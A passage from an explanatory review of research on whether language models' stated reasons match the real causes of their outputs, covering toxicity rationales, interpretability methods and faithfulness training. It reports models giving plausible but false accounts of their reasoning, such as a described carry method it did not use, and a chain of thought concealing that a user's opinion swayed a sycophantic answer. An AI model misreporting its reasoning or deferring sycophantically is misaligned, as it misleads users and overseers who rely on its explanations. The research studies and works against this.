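Llama 70B's answers confirmed its full set of reasons in more than 90% of cases. The smaller models did much worse. Llama 8B's answers described its reasons as enough in about 40% to 60% of cases, but added more reasons at least 80% of the time. Llama 3B and Ministral often did not answer the question and only repeated that the text was toxic.

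When asked about single reasons, Llama 70B did badly too. The score for this stage is

RS = w · C · (1 − I),

where w is 1 if the model says the reason is sufficient, 0.5 if it is doubtful and 0.1 if it says no. C is the model's confidence in that answer, calculated from its token probabilities, and I is high if the model adds further reasons that are confident and new. A firm yes with nothing added scores close to 1, while a no can't score above 0.1. Llama 70B averaged between 0.06 and 0.14 on the five collections, and Llama 8B between 0.34 and 0.38. Llama 70B usually answered the question, but said that one reason wasn't enough.

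A model can say without contradiction that three reasons together are enough and that none of them is enough alone, though Mothilal and colleagues treat such answers as a failure to grasp how reasons relate to a verdict. People often judge offensiveness this way. Someone might find it only slightly objectionable that the post treats hiring women as a concession, yet call the post toxic because of everything it suggests taken together. Saying that no single reason sufficed would also be a correct description of a classifier that adds up weak signals until they pass a threshold. The low score shows disagreement with the researchers' rule, and whether the model was inconsistent depends on whether it had accepted that rule.

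The rule for non-toxic posts is no more reliable. A model might call a post harmless because it contains no insult and because its tone is polite. These reasons overlap, so the verdict may still be justified after one is dropped. A model can also score well by calling almost any set of reasons insufficient, whatever its verdict on the post. This is mainly why Ministral did best on this part, averaging 0.30.

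Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent standard to check their scores against. Their method also needs token probabilities, which rules out many closed models, and they tested no frontier model. A stronger model might follow the questions better than Llama 3B did, but that wouldn't settle whether one reason *should* be enough.

### What a contradiction proves

Most rationales are claims about the input or its subject. For example, "It implies that women are less qualified" is about the post, and "Snowboarding is not done outside" is about snowboarding. When two such claims contradict each other, at least one is false and therefore a bad reason, but the false claim may still have led the model to its answer. A contradiction is direct evidence of unfaithfulness only when the model makes a claim about itself, such as "I would call any post with this implication offensive",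 and then acts otherwise.

In practice the distinction is less clear, because people use a model's reason to predict what it will do elsewhere. If a model justifies its answer about the river by comparing hemispheres, but doesn't use that comparison when the question is reversed, its first explanation left out whatever determined when the comparison applied. Establishing this takes many runs, because one pair of conflicting answers could come from random sampling or from a question that people would read in two ways.

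Consistency among a model's answers is weaker evidence than inconsistency, because the answers can agree and still leave out what caused the prediction. The classifier that reacts to "hire" and "women" could output the implication about women's qualifications as its reason on every run, and its answers to follow-up questions could be that this reason is enough and no others are needed, without any mention of the two words.

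Arcuschin and colleagues recommend using chains of thought to discount unreliable answers rather than to certify correct ones. The same applies to the questions a moderator asks the model. If the model contradicts itself about a post, she has grounds to set its reason aside and read the post again. Even if its answers are consistent, she still has to check how it handles "we are delighted to hire more women".

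## Why stated reasons differ from actual causes

A model can give the same false reason on every run, because its usual training never compares the reason with the computation that produced the prediction. Better annotators or more data wouldn't add that comparison. Researchers have also proposed other causes, and some of the evidence now comes from studying the models' internals.

### Learning the reasons that people give

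When a model writes its label y before its rationale ε, the probability of both together is p(y | x) · p(ε | x, y), where x is the post. Training on human examples minimises the negative logarithm of this product, which is a sum of two terms:

loss = −log p(y | x) − log p(ε | x, y).

The first term rewards the model for predicting the annotator's label, and the second for predicting the annotator's reason. Neither term depends on how the model arrived at the label.

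Two hypothetical classifiers detect posts that demean women. The word classifier flags any post that contains both "hire" and "women". The meaning classifier determines what a post implies about women and flags it if the implication is demeaning. In their training data, the demeaning posts are exactly those containing both words, so both classifiers give each post the same label. In this example, for posts like the one about hiring standards, 70% of annotators write "it implies that women are less qualified" and 30% write "it treats hiring women as a concession".

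If we treat each reason as a single unit, the second term averages 0.61 when a model gives these reasons with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. This is the lowest possible average, whichever classifier chose the label. If the word classifier instead gave a probability of 0.5 to "it contains the words *hire* and *women*" and split the rest between the original two reasons in the same proportions, the average would rise to 1.30. Training therefore pushes the word classifier away from its only faithful reason, because no annotator wrote it. The meaning classifier learns a faithful reason only because people happen to give that reason.

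When the word classifier flags "we are delighted to hire more women", it will probably still write that the post implies women are less qualified, because that explanation usually followed the label in training. Adding the post to the training data as a harmless example would correct the classifier's rule, but it wouldn't teach the classifier to report the rule it used.

General-purpose language models learn mostly from ordinary text, in which people give reasons for their judgements and describe methods for solving problems. A model learns to predict those words. Even an honest account describes the writer's thinking, not the model's.

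The argument doesn't show that models' reasons are usually false, because imitating people will produce a faithful reason when a model reaches its label roughly as people do. This fits the earlier finding that explanations helped observers predict ordinary decisions, but not behaviour that researchers had selected for being unexpected.

### Reading its own internal states

A modern language model uses the same network to produce the label and the reason. While it writes the reason, its attention layers can use the internal states it computed for earlier tokens, including many of those that led to the label. The notation p(ε | x, y) therefore understates the information available for writing the reason, because it shows only the post and the label.

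Training could even encourage the model to base its reason on the internal states behind its prediction. The meaning classifier already represents the implication that women are less qualified, and it can easily reuse that state to predict what an annotator would write. The word classifier has no such state, so it has to work out the implication when it writes the reason. A faithful reason is therefore possible, and sometimes easier to produce, but the loss doesn't require one.

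Some evidence suggests that models can learn to use information about their own internal activity. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to describe what happened when the researchers replaced parts of a model's internal activity. Each model described the effects of changes to its own activity better than the other model did. The evidence is mixed on whether models have the same advantage in predicting their own behaviour.

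The label a model outputs also depends on sampling, which happens outside the network. If the model gives "offensive" a probability of 0.3 and the software draws it, then to explain this accurately, the model would have to say that the less likely label came up by chance. But the model continues from "offensive" as it would from any other text, and the reasons it learned from were written to defend a label, not to report a random draw.

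### Preference training, complexity and early answers

Most chatbots also go through preference training, in which people or another model compare responses and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Raters see the post, the label and the reason, but not the chatbot's computation, so they can reward a reason only for how good it looks. The crowd workers in the study by Hase and colleagues, for example, preferred explanations that gave away the label over ones that helped an observer. Preference training plausibly makes reasons more convincing without making them more faithful, and may even make them less faithful.

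The evidence on this is indirect and suggests the opposite. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) compared base versions of Google's Gemma 2 models with chat versions, which were further trained to follow instructions and suit users. The chat versions generally scored higher on a measure of faithfulness based on internal states. But the base models had three worked examples in their prompts and the chat models had none, which may explain part of the difference. A controlled test would start from one model, vary only whether raters rewarded convincing reasons, and measure faithfulness.

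A model's computation may also be too spread out to describe in a sentence. Feldhus and Kopf explain that a single neuron often responds to unrelated inputs, because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. In one study they discuss, GPT-4 wrote descriptions of 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and each description was scored on how well it predicted the neuron's activity. Only about 1,000 descriptions, or 0.3%, scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

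Researchers have found in tests that neurons are hard to describe, but decisions aren't necessarily as hard. The word classifier's rule might involve millions of arithmetic operations, but it still fits in one short sentence. Complexity is a good explanation for why a stated reason leaves things out, but not for why a model would give a different reason when a short, accurate one exists.

A model's answer may also be fixed before it starts to explain. This is always the case when the label comes first, though that doesn't make the reason false. When a chain of thought comes first, whether the answer is already fixed is an open question, which researchers have tested by altering the reasoning. In Parcalabescu and Frank's experiments on e-SNLI, shortening the reasoning usually left Llama 2 7B chat's answer unchanged.

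When writing poetry, a language model can select the last word of a line before it writes the rest of the line. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines a couplet by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing these features or adding others changed how likely the model was to end the line on a given word. The researchers found planned words in about half the poems they examined.

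A model that can choose a rhyme and then write a line leading to it can presumably also choose a verdict and then write an argument for it. But rhyming requires a planned ending in a way that arguing doesn't, so the poems don't show how often models produce reasons this way. The proposed causes can also operate together, and experiments that change the training can separate them more directly.

### People who misreport their own reasons

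Psychologists have found a similar mismatch in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking shoppers which of four pairs of stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people tended to choose the one on the far right. None mentioned its position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly all denied it had mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often infer the causes of their behaviour from common ideas about what would plausibly cause it. Part of their evidence was that outsiders who guessed at the causes gave much the same answers as the participants. Similarly, when Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanations with those from a different model, most of the explanations' benefit remained.

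The comparison has limits. Models learn to explain themselves from text written by people, so they may have copied the human habit rather than developed it for similar reasons. A shopper relies on memory, while a model can still access many of the internal states it computed before choosing its label. Nisbett and Wilson also focused on cases where people were wrong, and accepted that people will be right when the real cause is also the plausible one. Their study makes the models' errors less surprising, but it isn't evidence about what happens inside a model.

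### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers

A model's account of how it did a sum can differ from how it computed the answer. For example, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

An analysis of the model's internal activity found two parallel paths, neither of which carried a 1. One estimated the sum at about 92. In the other, features for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 made answers ending in 5 more likely. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

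The explanation is plausible and describes a valid method, but the model didn't use that method. A faithful explanation would have been just as short ("I estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately"), so complexity can't be the cause here. The factorization argument explains the case better, because textbooks often describe carrying digits, while hardly anyone writes about adding numbers by two parallel routes. Lindsey and colleagues similarly distinguish between how a model learns to add and how it learns to explain addition.

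A model's account can also be broadly right. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", a natural explanation is that Dallas is in Texas and Austin is the capital of Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas that contributed to the answer. When they suppressed these features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside the two-step one, so this explanation would be correct but incomplete.

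These findings come from a method called an attribution graph. The researchers train a replacement model that imitates the original but uses 30 million features in place of some of its neurons. For a given prompt, they trace which features influence which others, remove the minor ones and group the rest by meaning. The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, because the replacement doesn't reproduce it perfectly and takes the original's attention patterns as given. It is therefore important to check the graph by changing the features in the original model, as in the Texas test.

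The graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The published examples are selected successes, and the researchers say that even these cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The addition example therefore shows that a model's stated reason can differ from the actual cause, but not how often this happens.

Other researchers describe the arithmetic differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and they propose that the models add by manipulating these helices, much like turning the hands of a clock. In *a geometric calculator*, Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, describes an addition module that solves several smaller problems at once. For 6 + 8, it finds the remainders when the sum is divided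 by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4, and does the same for other divisors.

Different models may add in different ways, or some of these accounts may describe one mechanism at different levels of detail. For instance, the remainder after division by 10 is the last digit. A faithful explanation could use any of these levels, but an explanation that describes carrying a 1 doesn't match any of them.

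### Activation patching

Attribution graphs take a lot of interpretation, so they are hard to apply to hundreds of explanations. Activation patching is simpler. It copies an activation, the list of numbers that represents a token at one layer of the network, from one run of the model into another to see what the activation contributes.

Activation patching takes three runs. In the clean run, the model reads the post about hiring standards and gives "offensive" a probability of, say, 0.9. In the corrupted run, the experimenter replaces "women" with "engineers", and the probability drops to 0.2. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted post again, but the experimenter replaces one activation with its counterpart from the clean run. If the probability rises to 0.7, that activation has an effect of 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, out of a total drop of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Repeating this for each token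 and layer produces a table showing where in the network the difference between the two posts affects the prediction.

Yeo and colleagues made one table of each activation's effect on the model's answer and another of its effect on the explanation, averaged over all the explanation's words. Their score, Causal Faithfulness (CaF), is the cosine similarity of the two tables, so it depends only on the proportions between the effects. If two activations have effects of 0.6 and 0.2 on the answer and 0.3 and 0.1 on the explanation, the score is 1.

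Parcalabescu and Frank's CC-SHAP uses the same formula as CaF, but CaF compares layers as well as words. Yeo and colleagues argue that patching is also more reliable than Shapley values, which depend on incomplete texts that a model would seldom encounter. They tested this by changing a few words to reverse the correct answer. Patching ranked the changed words above the rest in nearly 95% of cases, while Shapley values did so in 12% of cases for the changed version. But this test favours patching, because patching measures the effect of those same changes.

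They tested three sizes of Gemma 2 with 100 examples per task. These are the scores, multiplied by 100, for commonsense questions (CoS-E) and for spotting statements that defy common sense (ComVE):

| Task and model size | Base: accuracy | Base: CaF | Chat: accuracy | Chat: CaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E, 2 billion | 42% | 13 | 58% | 25 |
| CoS-E, 9 billion | 58% | 18 | 76% | 39 |
| CoS-E, 27 billion | 68% | 34 | 76% | 37 |
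| ComVE, 2 billion | 52% | −6 | 69% | 44 |
| ComVE, 9 billion | 68% | 24 | 91% | 40 |
| ComVE, 27 billion | 86% | 39 | 95% | 51 |

Larger and more accurate models generally scored higher for faithfulness, and so did models whose explanations GPT-4o rated as more plausible. Yeo and colleagues are cautious about the link with plausibility because they tested only six models. If the link held, it would be encouraging, since more convincing explanations would usually be more faithful.

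A high score is weaker evidence of faithfulness than the name suggests, because the model writes its explanation after its answer and usually argues for that answer. An activation that makes the model more likely to answer "offensive" will tend to make it more likely to argue for "offensive" too, whether or not the argument describes what caused the answer. Like CC-SHAP, the score does not take into account what the explanation claims.

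Patching can also miss causes. A model processes text from left to right, so everything before the first changed word is identical in the clean and corrupted runs, and patching those positions has no effect. In the example, "hire" comes before "women", so the table would show no effect at "hire" even for the word classifier, which needs both words. To reduce this problem, Yeo and colleagues chose examples in which the important words came early. Their replacements also had to have as many tokens as the original words.

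### States that a model can put into words

Neither method directly addresses whether a model *could* report what caused its label. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) comes closer by looking for the internal states that a model can put into words. Its experiments mostly use Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The main tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation would affect what the model writes, now or later. For layer ℓ, the researchers compute

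J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one. The average covers 1,000 texts, so it captures what an activation tends to make the model say in general, not in one context. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual final step gives a ranked list of words.

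For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider component of the activations with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that needed an unstated step like this, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5.

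When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. A model might therefore be able to report its intermediate results truthfully even if it misdescribes how it adds. Nisbett and Wilson similarly thought that people could report the results of their thinking better than the process.

These reportable components account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations, but they have a large influence on what it reports. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They then tried to change its answer by swapping the representation of that concept with that of another. Swapping only the reportable part, about 6% to 7% of each representation, put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

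A model can use the same information in a task without using its reportable form. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the reportable component for "Spanish" with the one for "French":

| Task | Output before the swap | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
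| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage changes language (it did, for one French sentence) | yes | yes |

The pattern was the same across eight passages. After the swap, the model could keep writing Spanish while reporting that the language was French. The word "Spanish" also appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks, though it affected the output in only two. Finding a concept in a model's activations therefore doesn't show that it caused the answer.

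In a similar test with line lengths, the model continued a text and broke the line at about the right column, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked how long the lines were, it answered 46, and numbers now appeared in the lens throughout the passage. Changing these numbers from the forties to the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not affect where the model broke its lines. Asking about the length evidently put the information into a form the model could report. Even so, the model reported only the length, and to explain the line break it would also have to report that the length had caused it.

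In the result most relevant to classification, the researchers removed the ten strongest reportable components at each token. Sonnet 4.5 could still judge the sentiment of a text and the grammatical acceptability of a sentence about as well as before, but its accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell to near zero. A model might therefore label a post using information that isn't in reportable form, then build a reason from information that is. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the researchers didn't test offensive language or ask for reasons, and they left in place any word already among the model's ten most likely outputs, which could include the label itself.

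The lens relies on the assumption that the important concepts correspond to single tokens. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and some concepts may not appear at all. The lens also doesn't show how the concepts it lists are related, so "women", "hire" and "unqualified" could appear together without showing which one led to the label. The researchers can't make sense of some lists, and they can't yet predict which tasks will depend on reportable states.

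### Translating activations into sentences

Sentences can express relations that a list of words can't. The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, uses two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation h and writes a description z. The second reads only z and tries to reconstruct the activation as ĥ. Training both together minimises the average of

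‖h − ĥ(z)‖²,

the squared distance between the original activation and its reconstruction. Unlike the loss for ordinary rationales, this one does depend on the model's internal state. A description that leaves out something important about the activation will tend to produce a worse reconstruction.

But the loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable, since two networks could in principle communicate in a private code. To keep the text readable, the researchers first trained the two copies on summaries of the model's input text, then penalised the writer for drifting too far from its earlier style. After the training on summaries, the reconstructions captured 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations. Full training raised this to between 60% and 80%, so the descriptions still leave out a good deal.

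The descriptions also contain invented details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king who isn't in the text. The researchers found that such claims usually get the general theme right, and that claims repeated over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. They read the descriptions for recurring themes, not for details.

Such descriptions helped researchers find out why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. One message that received a Russian reply mentioned vodka, but that word apparently didn't cause the switch. The descriptions already referred to Russian before it, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker writing in English. This led the researchers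 to faulty training examples, with prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language.

"The user seems to be Russian" would have been closer to what happened inside the model than "The user mentioned vodka", which would have been a plausible but false reason for the reply. The faulty training data were also a cause, but it is not obvious how a model's stated reasons could include them, because the data shaped its weights before the conversation began.

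Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the descriptions to test whether they capture causes. Using the carrot couplet again, this time with Opus 4.6, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description at the end of the first line. They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house". They also report that automated investigators found the source of a deliberately misaligned model's behaviour more effectively with the descriptions. In the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, however, tools that read internal states did not help the observers.

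A description covers one token at one layer and may not include the activation's later effects. In both imaginary classifiers, an activation at the end of the hiring post could translate as "a sexist remark about women's qualifications". That activation would produce the label in the meaning classifier but might not affect it in the word classifier. An experimenter could remove the remark from the description, convert the edited description back into an activation and check whether the label changed. A change would be good evidence that the implication affected the label. If the label stayed the same, the result would be hard to interpret, since a comparable edit failed to change the rhyme about half the time.

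## Training models to give truer reasons

If the word classifier gives a false reason because training rewards the reasons people write, rewarding reasons that better match its own behaviour should make them truer. Several recent studies have tried this. Success would support this explanation but not prove it, since the new training might also compensate for some other cause of false reasons.

Nobody can write out a model's true reasons in advance, so researchers can't collect faithful explanations and train on them. They have to build the training target from something they can measure, such as whether removing a word changes the predicted label. A gain then mainly shows that the explanations improved on that measure.

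### Rewarding reasoning that predicts another answer

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a chain of thought if it lets an observer predict how the model would answer a related question. In one example, a woman has eaten the last doughnut, which her husband was saving for the morning. The question is whether this was morally unacceptable, and the prompt includes a remark that the user thinks the answer is no. GPT-OSS-120B answers no with that remark and yes without it.

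The model's original reasoning notes the user's opinion, then argues from moral standards that the matter is minor, as if the opinion had played no part. (Hase and Potts write that the reasoning doesn't mention the opinion at all, another sign of how slippery "mention" is.)

In training, the model first answers both inputs in the pair, one with the remark and one without. A second language model, the simulator, reads the version with the remark, together with the model's reasoning and answer, and predicts the model's answer to the other version. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful. The simulator also makes a prediction from the answer alone, and comparing the two predictions shows whether the reasoning helped, misled or made no difference.

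When the simulator doesn't predict correctly from a piece of reasoning, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning to state the influence. The copy has up to ten attempts to write a version that leads the simulator to the correct prediction. If the original reasoning passes for 80% of the questions and rewriting repairs 90% of the rest, 98% of the questions have a good example.

The model then learns from good and bad examples together. For a question x, with faithful reasoning and answer r⁺, y⁺ and unfaithful ones r⁻, y⁻, the loss is

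L = −R · log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4 · R · log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x)).

The first term makes the good example more likely, and the second makes the bad one less likely. The weight R is larger when the reasoning made the simulator's prediction better or worse. The researchers repeat the procedure for up to six rounds, with new answers from the model each time.

After training, the model's reasoning about the doughnut describes the act as inconsiderate, gives "yes" as the answer it would choose, and then includes a statement that it will adjust its response to fit the user's view. The final answer is still "no". The training procedure does not reward the model for ignoring the user's view, so the answer is as sycophantic as before, but a reader can now see the reason for it.

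### Thirty-five points and two points

The abstract reports a gain of 35 "accuracy points" with planted cues. The measure is actually the G-mean, which combines the share of influenced answers that the simulator catches (recall) with the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly leaves alone (specificity):

G-mean = √(recall · specificity).

A model that gave the cue as its reason every time would have perfect recall but no specificity, and would score zero. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, training raised GPT-OSS-120B's score by 35.2 points. The gains on four other datasets ranged from 31 to 48 points. Instructions helped much less than training. The best prompt, which described the test in detail, raised Qwen3-235B's score by 11 points, while training raised it by 36.

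The 2-point gain comes from a different kind of pair, in which a language model writes a related question with no planted cue. For instance, the first question might ask whether a man with a backpack is hiking, and the second might place him on a mountain trail. On SNLI, the sentence pairs behind e-SNLI, the simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points, partly because the answers had become easier to predict even without the reasoning. The reasoning's own contribution grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points. On a set of questions about justice, it grew from 1.5 to 3. On two other datasets, the answers became easier to predict but the reasoning's contribution did not grow, and on MMLU there was no gain.

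Some of the gap is a matter of scale. Suppose a cue sways 20 answers in 100, and training raises recall from 12% to 87% while false alarms stay at 3%. The G-mean goes from 34 to 92, but accuracy goes only from 80% to 95%. (Hase and Potts report roughly these recall figures for SNLI. They imply a G-mean gain above 50 points, more than the largest gain in the paper's own range, so the numbers don't quite fit together.)

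The larger cause is probably that a planted cue shows the model what it has to explain. Hase and Potts tested this by moving the cue to the second question, so that the model had to guess which cue was coming and describe in advance how it would react. When its reasoning discussed a planted answer key but the second question mentioned a professor, the reasoning didn't help the simulator. Ordinary questions can change in even more ways. Rewriting is also harder for these questions, and succeeds for at most 70% to 80% of failed chains, compared with nearly all of them when there are cues.

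The smaller figure is more relevant to a moderator. She can already see a remark in the prompt that an experienced colleague found the post harmless, but she can't see that the classifier reacts to "hire" and "women", and nothing in the post shows that those are the words to explain.

The training generalised well within tasks that used planted cues. On kinds of cue that were not in its training data, Qwen3-235B's score doubled from 35 to 70. A smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, trained only on MMLU, went from 25 to 72 on medical exam questions. But the gains did not transfer between planted cues and the generated questions. The training also generalised poorly for cues that argue *against* an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. Qwen3-235B learned its training examples of this kind perfectly, but its score on new questions rose only from 53 to 57. Hase and Potts suspect that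 language models handle negation badly. Whatever the reason, a model that had learned a general habit of reporting influences should have managed this whether a cue argued for or against an answer.

### Three other targets

Other researchers have used training targets closer to the causes of a single prediction. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained models to name the one word that mattered most. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, trained them to prefer explanations that, according to feature attribution, draw on the same words as the answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, by Li and colleagues, uses the results of experiments on the model as the target.

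| Study | Models | Tasks | Example of the gain | How far it generalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doi and colleagues | Tulu-2, 7B and 13B | Sentiment of tweets, SNLI, news topics | 13B on sentiment: 14% to 26% of named words pass the test | To other styles of explanation; to new tasks mainly when the model lists words |
| Admoni and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B | Commonsense and science questions | 8B on commonsense: average correlation from 0.18 to 0.21 | To other question sets, but not to other attribution methods |
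| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and others | Internal features, activation patching, hints in exam questions | Qwen3-8B on hints: 9% to 83% exactly right | To features and activations outside the training set |

To find the most important word, Doi and colleagues hid each word w of the input x in turn and measured how far the probability of the predicted label ŷ fell:

I(w | x) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w).

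They turned the winning word into three styles of explanation: the word itself, the text with that word hidden, and the text with the word replaced to reverse the label. An explanation passes if the corresponding edit changes the model's prediction. Training improved results for 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and style. Training on correct labels alone mostly didn't help, which supports the idea that the improvement came from training on the explanations.

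The pass rates are still low, but the constructed explanations' own pass rate limits how high they can go. For the 7B model on sentiment, the constructed explanations passed only 34% of the time, because often no single word decides whether a tweet is positive. After training, the model's own explanations passed 30% of the time.

A one-word target is also too coarse for the moderator to tell which of the two hypothetical classifiers she has, because both could learn to answer "women" for the post about hiring standards.

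Admoni and colleagues kept ordinary sentences. For each question they sampled five explanations of the model's answer, then compared the importance of each input word for the answer with its importance for the explanation. They used Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (m(m² − 1)),

where m is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's two ranks. Suppose the label depends most on "women", then "hire", "standards" and "lower", while the explanation depends most on "standards", then "women", "lower" and "hire". The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/60 = 0. An explanation with the same order as the label would score 1.

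The best and worst of the five then became the preferred and rejected examples for direct preference optimisation, which trained the model to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The paper makes the gains look larger than they are by reporting them as percentages of small numbers. The 13% improvement for Llama 3.1 8B on commonsense questions is a rise from 0.18 to 0.21 in the table. On easy science questions, Admoni and colleagues describe the worst explanations' score as nearly doubling, when it went from −0.019 to 0.018. They also take a check on a Qwen model as confirmation, though its scores barely changed. The worst score rose from 0.1083 to 0.1087, and the median fell slightly.

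The paper's most useful negative result came from training the model to imitate only the best explanations, which lowered the average correlation from 0.18 to 0.11. Good examples alone are apparently not enough when good and bad explanations read so much alike. Three annotators rated the plausibility of explanations at 2.92 out of 3 before the preference training and 2.88 after it, so a reader would hardly notice the difference that the training was meant to produce.

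Li and colleagues report by far the biggest improvement. In their hint task, Qwen3-8B had to state whether its answer to an exam question would change without the hint, and if so, to what. Before training, it almost always predicted no change. After training, it got both parts right 83% of the time, while a Llama model trained on the same facts about Qwen did so 58% of the time. When predicting the outcomes of activation patching, Qwen scored 64% and Llama 54%, compared with 5% without training.

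However, these questions name the possible cause, and the training by Karvonen and colleagues worked better for such questions than for full explanations. Training also makes the model that gives the explanation slightly different from the one being explained. Li and colleagues keep the target model fixed and train a copy to explain it, and they concede that this isn't strictly self-explanation.

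### Explanations of a model that has changed

Every study that prepares its explanations before training has this problem, because the explanations describe the model's old predictions and training changes the model. Doi and colleagues trained models to name important words, and the 13B model's accuracy on news topics fell from 82% to 60%. They report no significant drop in performance, but a fall of that size means that many predictions changed after the words explaining them had been collected.

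Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, ask which model the explanations then fit, the old one or the new one. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its own earlier behaviour with the loss

L = −log p(e | q) + λ · D_KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x)),

averaged over the training data. The first term teaches the explanation e in reply to a question q about what would happen without a cue. The second penalises the model for moving away from its original answers, whose probabilities are p₀. The penalty slows the drift but doesn't stop it, so on some inputs the old and new models behave differently, and the explanation has to side with one of them.

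Guo and colleagues used three tasks. In the first, a hint suggests an answer to an exam question. In the second, the model judges people's conduct in stories told in the first or third person. In the third, the user's stated role may affect whether the model refuses a request. Where old and new behaviour differed, the explanations matched the new behaviour in 79%, 82% and 63% of cases respectively, even though every training example had described the old behaviour. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

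This is encouraging, because a model that had only memorised facts about its earlier behaviour should have kept describing that behaviour. Agreement alone doesn't show which changed to match the other, since a model's behaviour could also drift towards its explanations. Two further results make it less likely that such drift accounts for all of the agreement. When other training altered the behaviour at the same time, the explanations changed too, without new labels. And when the researchers patched activations in the hint task, changes that moved the answer also tended to move the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty.

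Guo and colleagues think the explanations must stay broadly compatible with the model's current behaviour throughout training. Their test of different learning rates produced some evidence against this, so other conditions probably matter as well. The question names the cue, as it does in the study by Li and colleagues.

### From one measure to another

If training made explanations truer in general, it should also raise their scores on measures it didn't target. Admoni and colleagues tested this with two attribution methods. LIME hides random sets of words and fits a simple formula to the results, while layer integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a blank input to the real one. Training with one method brought little or no improvement on the other. For example, after training with layer integrated gradients on commonsense questions, the average correlation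 under LIME stayed at 0.177.

They attribute this to the methods capturing different notions of importance, and they describe the agreement between the two rankings as moderate. That agreement may be no better than chance. The methods chose the same best explanation about 20% of the time, which is what random choice among five would give. Their top threes overlapped by about 60%, which also equals chance if the figure is the average share in common. If so, an explanation that one method prefers is an arbitrary pick by the other's standards, and training a model on it would not be expected to improve the model's explanations by those standards.

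Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) focus on transfer between faithfulness measures in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. The paper, which is also chapter 6 of Sun's thesis, introduces a framework called FaithMATE and applies it to three models, two datasets and six measures. Contextual measures change the text the model reads, usually its own chain of thought, and check the effect on the answer. Parametric measures change knowledge stored in the model's weights.

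Training for parametric faithfulness consistently improved both kinds of score. Training for contextual faithfulness gave uneven results, and success on one contextual measure didn't always carry over to the others. Parcalabescu and Frank had already found that such tests disagree when run side by side, and these results show that the disagreement persists when a model is trained to do well on one of them.

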